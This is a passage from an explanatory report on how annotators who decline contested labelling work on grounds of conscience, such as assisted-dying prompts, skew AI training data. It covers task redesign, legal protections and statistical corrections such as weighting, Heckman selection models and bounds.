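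A second formula converts these into shares that add up to 100%. The share for each value is e^(*w*/0.262) divided by the sum of that expression over all four values. The researchers chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. If the person in the example had *w*(B) = 0.3 and *w*(J) = 0, the shares would be about 48% for autonomy, 22% each for beneficence and nonmaleficence, and 7% for justice.

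Twenty-five American physicians answered all 50 cases once, and 12 language models available in January 2026 answered each case ten times. The table shows results for the physicians as a group and for four of the models.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
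| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Eight of the 12 models were no further from the physicians' overall profile than 95% of individual physicians were. For the other four, including GPT 5.2, autonomy's share was only 6% to 13%. These results can change with each release. Chandak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and found that autonomy's share was 12% and that the model's usual recommendation differed from GPT 5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases.

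The models were far more consistent than the physicians as a group. Chandak and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the choices, which is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers split evenly. The median case had an entropy of 0.855 among physicians, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models, the median was 0. The models' answers varied no more on cases that divided the physicians than on others. The models' written explanations usually mentioned the values on both sides, but the recommendation stayed the same.

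This comparison is between repeated answers from one model and single answers from 25 people. An individual physician might be just as consistent if asked ten times, so consistency alone isn't a fault. The concern is that one model may advise a very large number of patients, who would otherwise have seen doctors with different priorities. RLHF might contribute to the consistency, since it can turn a modest majority preference into near-certainty, but the study did not test the cause.

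The exact shares are less reliable than the overall comparison. When eight physicians tagged the options again without seeing the original tags, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the tags. With the new tags, only half of the models kept the same top value, but the models' ranking by distance from the physicians changed little. Fifty choices are also too few to describe most individuals. For 14 of the 25 physicians, the data could not rule out that they gave all four values equal importance.

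### A proposal for comparing objectors and participants

VALUEPRISM has not yet compared clinicians who take part in a contested practice with those who object to it. The following design for making that comparison in assisted dying is a proposal.

1. Draw a random sample of clinicians from a professional register. Ask whether they would assess requests for assisted dying and, if not, why. Keep those who decline because of workload or pay separate from those who object.
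2. Pay all of them to answer the dilemmas, leaving out any that involve assisted dying. Allow them to refuse both options, and record each refusal.
3. Estimate *w* for the willing clinicians, and how much each *w* differs for objectors. If the differences are close to zero, the two groups have similar priorities as far as this method can tell.
4. Ask everyone to judge a few anonymous assisted-dying files, to see whether a difference in priorities predicts a difference in labels.

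The developer should compare the groups' actual choices as well as the inferred shares, because the choices don't depend on anyone's tags. With 100 clinicians in each group, the difference on a single dilemma would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so only large gaps would be detectable. If objectors made up 30% of qualified clinicians, and 40% of them chose an option that 65% of the others chose, leaving them out would overstate support for that option by 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points.

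Recruitment could undermine the design. The original panel gave about an hour without pay, most recruitment was through academic medical centres, and the analysis included only people who finished all 50 cases. Paying participants and sampling them at random would help, but the strictest objectors might still refuse.

The formula may also suit objectors badly. It adds up the four values, so enough of one can always outweigh another. But for someone who believes a doctor must never intentionally end a life, no amount of benefit can justify doing so. The sanctity of life also isn't one of the four values. The method might represent someone with this belief as giving great importance to nonmaleficence, or it might predict their choices poorly. The researchers should check whether it predicts objectors' choices as well as other clinicians'.

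Objectors' labels may still be needed even if decliners and participants have similar profiles. Two doctors can care equally about avoiding harm but disagree about whether helping a dying patient end their life is a harm. The fourth step uses the files to detect that disagreement, which the dilemmas alone could miss.

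## Changing the work so that objectors can contribute

A follow-up can show how decliners would have judged a few items, but it doesn't supply the many labels needed to train a model. To get those, the developer has to offer work that more objectors will accept. No one appears to have redesigned an annotation task for moral objectors and measured how many returned, so most of the evidence comes from research on distressing content and from medicine.

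A redesign can also attract only the mildest objectors. Of the 200 people who declined the assisted-dying task, 40 would have approved of the first answer. Suppose a new version brings back 100 of the 200. If those 100 are typical, 20 of them approve, and measured approval falls from 60% to 55.6%, compared with the true 52%. If they include all 40 who would have approved, measured approval falls only to 57.8%, and halving the number of decliners removes only about a quarter of the skew.

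### Describing the work before people accept it

Objectors need to know what a task involves before they can decide whether it is acceptable. Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, discussed content warnings with 15 designers of crowdwork tasks, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform representatives. Workers wanted specific warnings, but several designers feared these would put people off.

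*Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 task designers, some of whom also worried that a warning would influence the answers of people who stayed. One preferred to describe a task on sensitive topics as collecting opinions about a computer system. The paper notes that there is little evidence that warnings harm data quality. A vague description may also just delay the problem, because objectors can still leave when they discover the real subject.

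A warning helps people refuse, but it doesn't bring anyone back unless it also offers them other work. The developer could explain that some questions concern assisted dying, and that annotators may skip these or judge existing answers without writing any. The notice should also state the purpose of the labels, since someone might be willing to help measure public opinion but not to help train a chatbot. Workers seldom seem to have this information. For *The People Behind the Screens*, the trade union federation UNI Global Union interviewed more than 40 workers in six countries about content moderation and found none whose employer had explained what the labelling was for.

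### Refusing single items

If 10 of 100 items concern assisted dying, an objector who can skip those 10 may still label the other 90. If the objector can't skip them, the developer could lose all 100 labels. One worker told Qian, Suh and colleagues that part of a task had been too distressing, but that they "had no option than to complete it". Several workers wanted partial pay for people who stop because of the content. One designer agreed, and would still use the data from unfinished tasks.

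Letting people skip questions does not help with the 10 contested items, and it can increase the skew. Of the 800 participants, 320 disapprove of the first answer. If 40 of them use a new skip button, approval among the rest rises to 63.2%, and the skew grows from 8 points to 11. When someone refuses a question, the developer should therefore ask a different one about the same item, which the person may also refuse.

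Skipping also costs money. To get five labels on an item that a fifth of people skip, a developer has to show it to six or seven people, and should pay all of them for their time, including those who skip. A platform representative suggested that workers who refuse a harmful question could answer five extra harmless ones for the same pay. That would give objectors who need the money a reason to answer against their conscience. Offering one replacement of similar length would be fairer.

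If most of a team refuses to work on a subject, a few people end up labelling all of it. UNI Global Union heard about a team leader who gave every sexually explicit item to one worker, apparently the most skilled at that kind of moderation. This is hard on the worker, and the labels reflect one person's standards.

Some platforms let workers filter out whole categories of sensitive tasks. One designer in the *Locating Risk* interviews chose not to limit recruitment to people who had opted into such tasks, because the study needed people who were sensitive to the content. This solved the selection problem but exposed people to material they had not agreed in advance to see. Letting people refuse individual items would protect them better and still keep some of their labels.

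### Replacing images with text

An opponent of hunting who won't look at photographs of dead animals might be willing to read descriptions of them. There seems to be no direct evidence on this substitution, but experience with blurred images suggests a problem. Moderators told UNI Global Union that the blur hid details they needed to label images precisely. Their performance scores fell, so they often turned the blurring off.

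A description can lose important details too. "A hunter kneels beside a dead deer" leaves out the hunter's expression and the animal's condition, which may determine whether the photograph is gratuitously cruel. Whoever writes the description chooses what to include, so their values can skew the labels even if objectors take part.

A developer can measure the effect of the format by showing photographs to some willing annotators and descriptions to others. Suppose 40% of those shown photographs see a violation, compared with 30% of those shown descriptions. If 50% of objectors see a violation in the descriptions, the gap between objectors and willing annotators is 20 points. Comparing the objectors with the willing annotators who saw photographs would make the gap appear to be only 10 points. Writing descriptions adds to the cost and mainly helps people who find the images distressing. Someone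 who refuses to help the platform moderate hunting content at all will probably object to text as well.

### Rewriting one task

Suppose annotators are told to "Write the best answer helping a patient request assisted dying." They can do this only by accepting that the chatbot should help and then writing the answer themselves. The developer could instead have willing annotators or a model draft several answers, and ask everyone else to judge them using these questions.

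| Question | What the developer learns |
|---|---|
| Should a chatbot explain how to request an assisted death always, in some situations or never? | Opinions on the permission question, which the developer stores separately |
| Which statements about the law in this answer are wrong? | Possible errors, which a lawyer can check |
| Does the answer leave out or exaggerate any risk to the patient? | Risks that one side may overlook or overstate |
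| What should a doctor check before accepting such a request? | Safeguards that the answer should mention |
| Does the answer describe palliative care accurately? | Gaps that a specialist can help to fill |
| If the chatbot is going to reply, which of these two drafts should the patient see? | A preference label for the reward model |

Each question should include the option "I would rather not judge this". Willing annotators should answer the same questions, because otherwise differences in wording could explain a difference between the groups. The last question matters most for RLHF, since it lets an objector influence how the reward model ranks the drafts without endorsing the practice.

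The objector still chooses between drafts that other people wrote. To widen the choice, the developer could also change the writing task to "A patient asks how to request an assisted death. Write the answer you think they should receive." Some objectors would write about pain relief, and others would explain why the chatbot should not help. A company that follows Coyne's extension model may decide not to train on these answers.

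The new questions can fail in several ways. If the developer treated every omitted risk as a reason to reject an answer, too many answers would be rejected, much as happened with factual features in Balagopalan and colleagues' work. If the developer drops the permission question, the data will contain objectors' knowledge of risks but not their main opinion. Some objectors will also refuse to correct legal errors, because a more accurate answer makes it easier for a patient to apply.

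Questions about risks may also make everyone more critical. To test this, the developer can randomly give half of the willing annotators only the final question and the other half the whole form. If the two halves prefer different drafts, the extra questions have changed their judgments. Without this test, a developer could, even unintentionally, choose questions that produce the labels it wants.

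Asking people to explain their views can also burden them. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) invited annotators of hateful content to talk about their own experiences of marginalisation, and several described discrimination or religious hostility. The researchers limited the conversation's length and did not press people who gave brief answers on sensitive subjects. Similarly, objectors should not have to defend their faith to complete the form.

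### Reserving places on a panel

A developer can require that objectors judge every contested item. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) similarly kept posts about well-being only if they had at least four ratings from each of two groups. This rule guarantees that both groups contribute, but applying it to objectors would discard the items they most often refuse to judge. Equal numbers also give a small group too much influence on the average. With four participants and four objectors per item, expected approval of the first answer would be 40% rather than 52%.

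The number of places matters just as much when a panel decides by majority vote. The table shows how often a panel of five would approve the first answer if members voted independently.

| Panel of five | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| All participants | 68% |
| Drawn at random from all 1,000 people | 54% |
| Four participants and one objector | 54% |
| Three participants and two objectors | 38% |

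Reserving one place for an objector closely reproduces the decisions of a random panel, because objectors make up a fifth of this population, while reserving two overcorrects. Discussion might also help, since mixed mock juries remembered the evidence better, but it takes time, and a lone objector may give way to the others. A company could also choose an objector who rarely disagrees with it, so it should select at random from those willing to serve, although the strictest objectors will still be missing.

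### The dispute over refusing

All of these changes leave people free to refuse. Wilkinson (2017), in *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care*, argues that clinicians should refuse less often. On this view, clinicians should provide a treatment they believe is wrong if it is legal, their colleagues would provide it, and the patient or family asks for it.

He discusses objections both to continuing treatment and to stopping it. In 2008, three doctors reportedly refused to keep treating Samuel Golubchuk, an 84-year-old with brain damage and multiple organ failure, whose family wanted treatment to continue. In a British case, doctors declined to disconnect the ventilator of Miss B, a paralysed woman whom psychiatrists had found competent. She received treatment against her wishes for more than a year before a court upheld her right to refuse it.

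Wilkinson gives three main reasons for setting an objection aside.

1. Patients are entitled to make decisions about their own lives. This is strongest when they refuse treatment, but a doctor also limits their choice by withholding something that other doctors would provide.
2. It is unjust for care to depend on who is on duty. In one intensive-care unit, the rate at which doctors limited treatment varied 15-fold between clinicians.
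3. Doctors who disagree with both the law and their colleagues should consider that they may be mistaken. When the ethics are uncertain, the patient's values should guide the decision.

He adds that refusing burdens the colleague who takes over and may make the patient feel judged. Some object that nobody can have a duty to do what they believe is wrong. He replies that conscience gives a doctor one reason among several, and the others may outweigh it. He accepts that his appeal to uncertainty may not persuade someone who is certain of a religious prohibition, but he thinks people in public service shouldn't impose their religious views on those they serve.

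One argument for protecting conscience is that a doctor who believes disconnecting a ventilator is killing will have to live with having done it, and knowing that it was legal may be little comfort. According to Wilkinson, a guideline from the American Thoracic Society suggests that accommodating objections protects clinicians' autonomy and moral integrity, and may improve care. Another argument is that objectors can be right. Wilkinson acknowledges that doctors have widely accepted practices that later looked seriously wrong, but he thinks the objector should provide the treatment and campaign to change the rules. Open refusal, however, can help a profession discover that its rules are wrong.

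Wilkinson's argument is about what clinicians should choose to do, and he does not want to force anyone. He accepts that institutions may need to accommodate objectors, as long as patients still get their treatment.

Wilkinson's reasons are weaker for annotation. No patient is waiting for a particular annotator, and a willing person can usually write the answer. Differences between doctors can be unfair to patients, but the developer often needs to measure how annotators differ. If the ethics are uncertain, the developer may be mistaken too, which is a reason to keep the objectors' judgments. Annotators may also find it harder to campaign, because confidentiality agreements discourage moderators from raising concerns about their work, according to UNI Global Union. Wilkinson's argument supports inviting objectors to set their views aside for handling questions, but gives little support for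 making them write answers they consider wrong.

### Labels given under pressure

Forcing objectors to label might not produce honest labels anyway. Suppose the developer could make all 200 objectors rate the first answer. If they rated honestly, approval among the 1,000 people would be 52%. If they clicked at random, it would be 58%. If they disapproved of everything in protest, it would be 48%, which would change the majority label. All three figures are closer to the truth than the 60% from participants alone, but the developer couldn't tell which kind of labels it had collected. Random clicking would also hide which answers the objectors considered worse.

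Direct evidence of such behaviour among annotators is lacking. One designer in the *Locating Risk* interviews thought that people might type a single word when a question forced them to recall a trauma, but this was a guess, and it concerned distress rather than objection. A closer parallel is a survey of 66 children's and neonatal nurses, cited by Wilkinson, in which 45% had acted against a medical instruction because of their conscience. Seventeen percent had voiced dissent, and 10% had openly or covertly declined to follow an order. The survey was small and did not involve labelling, but it shows that some people resist instructions without saying so.

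Attention checks catch only carelessness, so a protesting objector who reads carefully would pass them. In each set of 30 posts, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* included three checks that specified which label to choose, and it discarded the work of any participant who failed two.

### What the law protects

US law protects some refusals of conscience. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate employees' religious beliefs unless this causes undue hardship. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the law, says in its guidance *Section 12* (2021) that religion includes non-theistic moral beliefs held as strongly as traditional religious ones, but not political or economic philosophies unless they are part of a wider religious belief system. An employee who regards assisted dying as killing may therefore have a claim, while one who objects to AI because it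 replaces workers probably does not.

According to OCWR (2026), the office responsible for workplace rights in Congress, courts typically require employees to show that their belief conflicted with a job requirement, that they told the employer, and that they were penalized for not complying. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Groff v. DeJoy*, an employer who claims undue hardship must show a substantial burden on the business as a whole. That would be difficult for a company that can easily give the task to someone else.

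The usual accommodations listed by the EEOC include relieving the employee of the task, swapping assignments and transferring the employee to another job. These protect objectors but leave their judgment out of the labels, so the developer should also offer them the rewritten questions. Title VII doesn't cover genuinely independent contractors, and many platforms classify their workers as contractors. The European Union has made it easier for platform workers to claim employee status. Mondaq's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms and Individuals Working for Them* describes a legal presumption of employment, which platforms can rebut. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it.

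In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty that covers platform workers whether or not they are employees. The vote was 406 to 8, with the United States opposed. The treaty applies to data labelling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Article 5 of the treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), gives workers the right to leave work without undue consequences if they reasonably believe it poses "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health".

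De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads this as protecting online workers from continued exposure to harmful content. A moderator who is becoming ill from violent videos could rely on it, but an annotator whose only objection is moral probably could not. The treaty has no conscience clause, but it prohibits platforms from closing an account on discriminatory grounds, which might help someone who lost work because of their religion. It binds only countries that ratify it and can't come into force before June 2027.

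### Whether refusing costs people work

UNI Global Union recommends that moderators be allowed to move to a different queue of content without penalty, and Stanford HAI's student group also proposes reassignment to less toxic projects. But two moderators told the union that when they switched off the most disturbing content, they often received few or no tasks. The platform treated them as inactive and did not pay them for that time.

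Those are only two accounts, but many annotators could not easily afford the same loss. In the US survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, data workers earned a median of $15 an hour, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. Some moderators depend on productivity bonuses for up to half their income, according to UNI Global Union, so skipping even a few items could be expensive.

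Higher pay for contested work might not solve this. Several workers in the study by Qian, Suh and colleagues wanted the extra pay, but one designer worried that it would tempt people to accept material they would rather avoid. Paying the same for the contested task and its replacement would remove that temptation. The developer can check whether refusal still carries a hidden penalty by comparing the tasks and pay that workers receive in the weeks after refusing with those of similar workers who did not refuse.

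## Correcting the data with weights, selection models and bounds

Even a well-designed task will leave some objectors out, so the developer may have to correct the labels it has. Weights make some participants' judgments count for more. Selection models estimate how the people who didn't take part would have judged, based on how the others came to take part. Bounds give the range that must contain the true figure. Each method makes a different assumption about the people who declined, and the participants' data can't show which assumption is right.

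### Turning weights into copies

To calculate weights, a developer sorts people into groups and compares each group's share of the target population with its share of the annotator pool:

weight = share of target population / share of annotator pool

In the assisted-dying example, observant people make up 36% of the 1,000 people but 20% of the 800 participants, so each of their labels gets a weight of 0.36 / 0.20 = 1.8. Everyone else's labels get a weight of 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8. If observant participants approve of the first answer 20% of the time and the others 70%, the weighted approval rate is 0.36 × 20% + 0.64 × 70% = 52%, which is the true figure when the data are missing at random.

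*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* proposes a simple way to use such weights in training, called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR). The developer multiplies all the weights by the same number, rounds each result to a whole number, and includes each label that many times. For example, multiplying weights of 1.8 and 0.8 by 1.25 gives 2.25 and 1, which round to 2 and 1, so every label from an observant participant appears twice.

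After rounding, observant people supply a third of the labels instead of 36%, and the estimate is 53.3% instead of 52%. Multiplying the weights by 5 gives exactly 9 and 4 and restores the 52%, but makes the dataset five times as large. A developer can avoid this by using the weights directly in training, so that an error on a label with a weight of 1.8 counts 1.8 times as much.

Neither approach adds information. The 160 observant participants now represent 360 people, so if one of them changed their answer, the estimate would move by 0.225 percentage points instead of 0.125.

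### Calibration and accuracy in the PAIR simulation

The PAIR researchers tested copying on 3,000 English tweets that real annotators had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. They drew 12 annotators' labels for each tweet and calculated the share who had called it offensive. They then simulated a population split equally between two types of people. Type A's probability of calling a tweet offensive was below that share, and type B's was above it by the same amount. The researchers varied this amount from 5 to 30 percentage points and drew the training labels at random using the resulting probabilities.

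The last column below shows the expected result for a tweet that half of the population finds offensive, when the amount is 30 points.

| Training data | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Expected share of "offensive" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 | 35% |
| Adjusted by copying | 6 | 3, each used twice | 50% |

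The adjusted data started from the pool of 6 type A and 3 type B. Type A made up two-thirds of that pool but half of the population, so the weights are 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2.

The researchers trained a text classifier on 2,000 tweets from each dataset, repeated the training five times with different random seeds, and tested the resulting models on 500 other tweets. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of annotators who called it offensive. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that are flagged, and is based only on the model's yes-or-no decisions.

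For offensive language, both unbalanced pools harmed calibration, and the harm grew as the difference between the two types increased. Copying restored calibration to about the level of the representative data. F1 barely differed across the four datasets, so a developer who checked only F1 would have missed the problem.

In the assisted-dying example, a model trained on the participants' labels would ideally predict 60% approval for the first answer, and a model trained on everyone's would predict 52%. Both predictions count as "approve", so the two models get the same yes-or-no score, although the first overestimates approval by 8 points. The difference matters if a platform removes posts above a set probability, or if someone reads the 60% as a measure of public support. It also matters in RLHF. If these percentages described a choice between two answers, the reward model would score the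 preferred one 0.41 above the other instead of 0.08.

The results for hate speech were much weaker. Only about 17% of the labels were positive, and copying did not clearly improve calibration or F1. When the two types differed moderately from the average, the model trained on representative data was worse calibrated than the others. The researchers suspect that there were too few positive labels for the make-up of the pool to make a noticeable difference. There were signs that copying helped on the 360 tweets that 40% to 60% of annotators had called hateful.

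The simulation also made weighting easy. Group membership explained the whole difference between the annotators, the researchers knew everyone's group, and every pool included some type B people, so the labels were missing at random. The study shows that copying can repair a model when that assumption holds, but it does not test what happens when people decline to take part on grounds of conscience.

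### When weights fail

If none of the strict objectors takes part, their share of the pool is zero, so the formula divides by zero and there are no labels to weight. Chang and Wiens (2024) discuss the same limit in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* for patients who never receive a diagnostic test. Weighting by the chance of a test works only if every kind of patient has some chance of receiving one, and the estimates become unstable as that chance approaches zero. If 4 of 200 strict objectors agree to label, each stands for 50 people, and one changed answer moves the estimate for all 1,000 people by 5 percentage points.

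The developer could merge the strict objectors with a larger group, such as all observant people. This avoids dividing by zero, but it assumes that the observant people who take part make the same judgments as those who don't would have made. In the missing-not-at-random version of the example, the observant participants were more accepting, and weighting by observance gave 56% instead of 52%.

Eckman and colleagues explain that weights remove selection bias only if they capture the characteristics that influence both who takes part and which labels people give. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people and 120 of the 200 decliners are women. Weighting by sex raises women's share of the data from 47.5% to 50%, but if the women and men who take part approve equally often, the estimate stays at 60%. Weighting by age does not change the estimate either if age is unrelated to approval among the participants.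 In the filmed mock trial, attitude to the death penalty predicted verdicts better than sex did.

Weighting by people's answers to a question about the practice itself works better, if a good population survey has asked the same question. In the earlier comparison, 85% of participants but only 72% of the population thought the law should allow assisted dying. Suppose that 66% of the participants who support legal assisted dying and 26% of those who oppose it approve of the first answer. Weighting the two groups to 72% and 28% gives 54.8% approval, which removes about 5 of the 8 points of skew. The other 3 remain because the opponents who take part are milder than those who decline.

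All of this depends on annotators describing themselves truthfully. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that some crowdworkers give false demographic details to protect their privacy. Objectors have even more reason to do so if they think they could lose work by answering honestly.

### Heckman's two equations

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method for data in which the missing people differ in ways that nobody recorded. It uses two equations. The first describes who takes part:

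A person takes part if *g*(recorded traits and circumstances) + *u* > 0

Here *g* is a score for how likely someone with those traits and circumstances is to accept, and *u* stands for everything unrecorded that makes the person more or less willing. The second equation describes the person's judgment, which the developer sees only if the person takes part:

judgment = *f*(recorded traits) + *e*

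Here *f* is the average judgment of everyone with those traits, and *e* stands for everything unrecorded that affects the judgment. The method depends on ρ, the correlation between *u* and *e*. If ρ is zero, the recorded traits explain the skew and weights are enough. If the same unrecorded conviction makes someone both refuse to take part and disapprove of the answer, ρ is positive, and the participants' average is too high:

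participants' average = *f*(recorded traits) + ρσλ

σ measures how widely *e* varies, and λ is the average of *u* among people who take part. λ is close to zero when almost everyone with the same traits and circumstances accepts, and large when few do. In the simplest version, the developer estimates λ from the first equation, adds it to the second as an extra predictor, and then subtracts its effect. Labels are often a yes or a no, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a study of credit scoring, describes a version of the model for such outcomes.

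To estimate ρ reliably, the developer needs something that affects whether people take part but not how they judge the answer. Economists call this an instrument. Suppose a developer randomly divides the people it invites between two recruiters. The first recruiter persuades 80% to take part, and 60% of them approve of the answer. The second persuades 90%, and 55.6% approve. Out of every 100 people invited, the first recruiter gets 48 approvals and the second gets 50. The second recruiter's 10 extra participants added only 2 approvals, which suggests that reluctant people are much less likely to approve.

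If the last 10, whom nobody persuaded, also approve 20% of the time, the figure for everyone is 52%. The standard Heckman model assumes that *u* and *e* follow bell curves, which implies that the most reluctant people approve even less often, and it gives about 51%. The choice of assumption makes little difference here, but it would matter more if the second recruiter had persuaded only 82%.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the method with neural networks on artificial data, where the true values were known. The unrecorded influences on selection and on the outcome had a correlation of 0.9. Howe focused on kinds of cases that were rarely selected and measured how often a model's 90% intervals contained the true values.

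| Method | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% |
| Weights based on each case's exact chance of selection | 43.1% |
| Heckman correction with an instrument | 88.9% |
| Heckman correction without an instrument | 40.3% |

Even perfect weights were worse than no correction, because they gave the most influence to the rarely selected cases, which were also the most unusual in unrecorded ways. The row without an instrument comes from a separate set of data, on which the uncorrected model scored only 28.8%. A second version of the Heckman model reached 84.7% without an instrument, but mainly because its intervals were wide, and its average prediction was still badly wrong.

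The artificial data followed the Heckman model's assumptions, so this is close to the best case for the model. Howe also applied the method, without an instrument, to published tables of AI test scores, from which researchers often omit some results. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimate of ρ reached its limit of 1 or −1, a common sign that the model has failed.

### Refusals in HIV surveys

Health researchers have used selection models on real refusals. Some household surveys in Africa offer everyone a blood test for HIV, and people who know or suspect that they have the virus may be more likely to refuse. Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, compared several corrections using surveys of 142,706 people in seven countries, of whom 84.1% took the test. They used the interviewer as the instrument because consent rates ranged from 60%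 to 100% between interviewers, while who asks has no effect on a person's HIV status.

The table shows their estimates of the share of men with HIV in three of the countries. Imputation fills in each missing result with a prediction based on people with similar recorded traits.

| | Tanzania | Malawi | Lesotho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who took the test | 84.0% | 69.8% | 76.7% |
| No correction | 3.3% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
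| Weights | 3.8% | 8.9% | 19.3% |
| Imputation | 5.4% | 16.5% | 19.1% |
| Selection model | 7.9% | 9.2% | 24.3% |
| Bounds | 2.7% to 20.1% | 5.9% to 34.8% | 14.9% to 39.1% |

The estimates differed greatly between methods, which a researcher who tried only one would not have seen. In Tanzania the selection model gave about twice the weighted estimate, which implies that about a third of the men who did not take the test had HIV. In Malawi the outlier came from imputation, and the selection model gave an estimate close to the weighted one.

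The selection model also depends on the assumed shape of the link between refusal and infection. Palma and colleagues tried 19 shapes. For Tanzanian men, one group of shapes gave HIV prevalence estimates of around 4% to 5%, and another gave 6% to 8%. Palma and colleagues used a shape from the second group because that group fitted the data better. They could not test whether the choice of interviewer was unrelated to HIV status, and they recommend assigning interviewers at random in future.

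Even with a good instrument, the result can be imprecise. McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2015), in *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*, estimated that 16.3% of men in Zambia had HIV, compared with 12.1% of those who took the test. The 95% interval ran from 11.0% to 18.4%, so it included the uncorrected figure. They conclude that refusal is hard to correct for statistically when a large share of people refuse. They also warn that when ρ is near its limit, the model may estimate that all or none of those who refused are infected.

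No one appears to have used a selection model to correct for annotators who refuse on grounds of conscience, and a good instrument would be harder to find for opinions than for HIV. A recruiter who speaks warmly about a chatbot might persuade more people to take part and also make them more likely to approve of its answers. Randomly varying the number of reminders seems safer, since an extra email probably won't change anyone's view of assisted dying. But if neither a recruiter nor a reminder can persuade the strict objectors to take part, the model's estimates of their judgments are extrapolated from people with milder views.

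### Bounds

Bounds require no assumption about the decliners' opinions. The lowest possible figure is the one in which every decliner disapproves, and the highest is the one in which every decliner approves. With *d* for the share who decline and *P* for the participants' average, as before:

(1 − *d*)*P* ≤ true approval rate ≤ (1 − *d*)*P* + *d*

For the first answer, the true approval rate lies between 0.8 × 60% = 48% and 48% + 20% = 68%. The range is as wide as the share who decline, however many people the developer invites.

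Answers from some of the decliners narrow the range a lot. In the follow-up of 50 decliners, 10 of the 40 who replied approved. Approval among all 50 is therefore between 20% and 40%, depending on how the other ten would have answered. This puts the overall rate between 48% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% and 48% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, before sampling error. Weighting the 40 replies to stand for all 200 decliners gives 48% + 0.2 × 25% = 53%, assuming the ten who did not reply resemble the 40 who did.

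The table adds the second answer in the batch, supposing that 10 of 40 decliners approved of that one too.

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants only | 60% | 55% |
| Bounds without follow-up | 48% to 68% | 44% to 64% |
| Bounds with follow-up | 52% to 56% | 48% to 52% |
| Follow-up replies weighted to stand for all decliners | 53% | 49% |
| True figure | 52% | 48% |

Another random draw of 50 decliners might have given a different result. Allowing for this widens the range for the first answer to about 50–59%, and for the second to about 46–55%. A majority probably approves of the first answer, but we can't tell whether a majority approves of the second.

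A developer can also narrow the bounds by making the mild assumption that people who refuse on principle are no more favourable than participants. This lowers the first answer's upper limit from 68% to 60%. This assumption is easier to defend than the claim that decliners and participants with the same traits judge alike, but it would be less convincing if most people had declined because of distress or low pay.

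Another approach is to calculate how low the decliners' approval rate would have to be to change the majority label. The label for the first answer changes only if fewer than 10% of decliners would approve, and the label for the second changes if fewer than 30% would. People who know the objectors' views may find it easier to judge whether approval could plausibly be that low than to estimate the exact rate.

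Bounds are harder to use in training than a single number, because a model needs particular labels to learn from. The developer can train one model on labels adjusted to the lower limit and another on labels adjusted to the upper limit, then compare their answers. Suppose the limits for the first answer, 48% and 68%, described a choice between it and one other answer. Under the formula from Slocum and colleagues, with a penalty strength of 0.1, the first answer would appear in 31% of outputs at the lower limit and more than 99.9% at the upper limit. With the narrower range from the follow-up, the figures are 69% and 92%. Testing the two models only on participants' labels could hide such a difference, since the models that predicted recovery after cardiac arrest agreed on known cases but differed on unknown ones.

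### Using language models to imitate the missing people

A cheaper option is to ask a language model to judge an answer as a devout opponent of assisted dying would. Opponents have published their arguments for decades, so a model may be able to reproduce them accurately. Social scientists already use language models to simulate survey respondents, a method they call silicon sampling.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the best case for using models to estimate a group's ratings. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with direct ratings from at least 50 members of the group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. The models also predicted a group's ratings better than individual people did, even people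 who belonged to the group.

However, an average of only three to five ratings is imprecise. If 20% of a group approves of an answer, the average of four members' ratings is typically off by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 40 ratings. More human ratings would reduce the error further, while repeated estimates from the same model brought only modest gains. Amin and colleagues say that people are still needed when a group is rare or very specific, or when taking part matters in itself. Both conditions apply to objectors. Under Coyne's authority model, for example, objectors have a right to a say, which a simulated objector can't exercise for them.

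Giving a model a demographic profile can make its judgments less like those of the group described. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models with 971 human annotators who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile moved the ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness.

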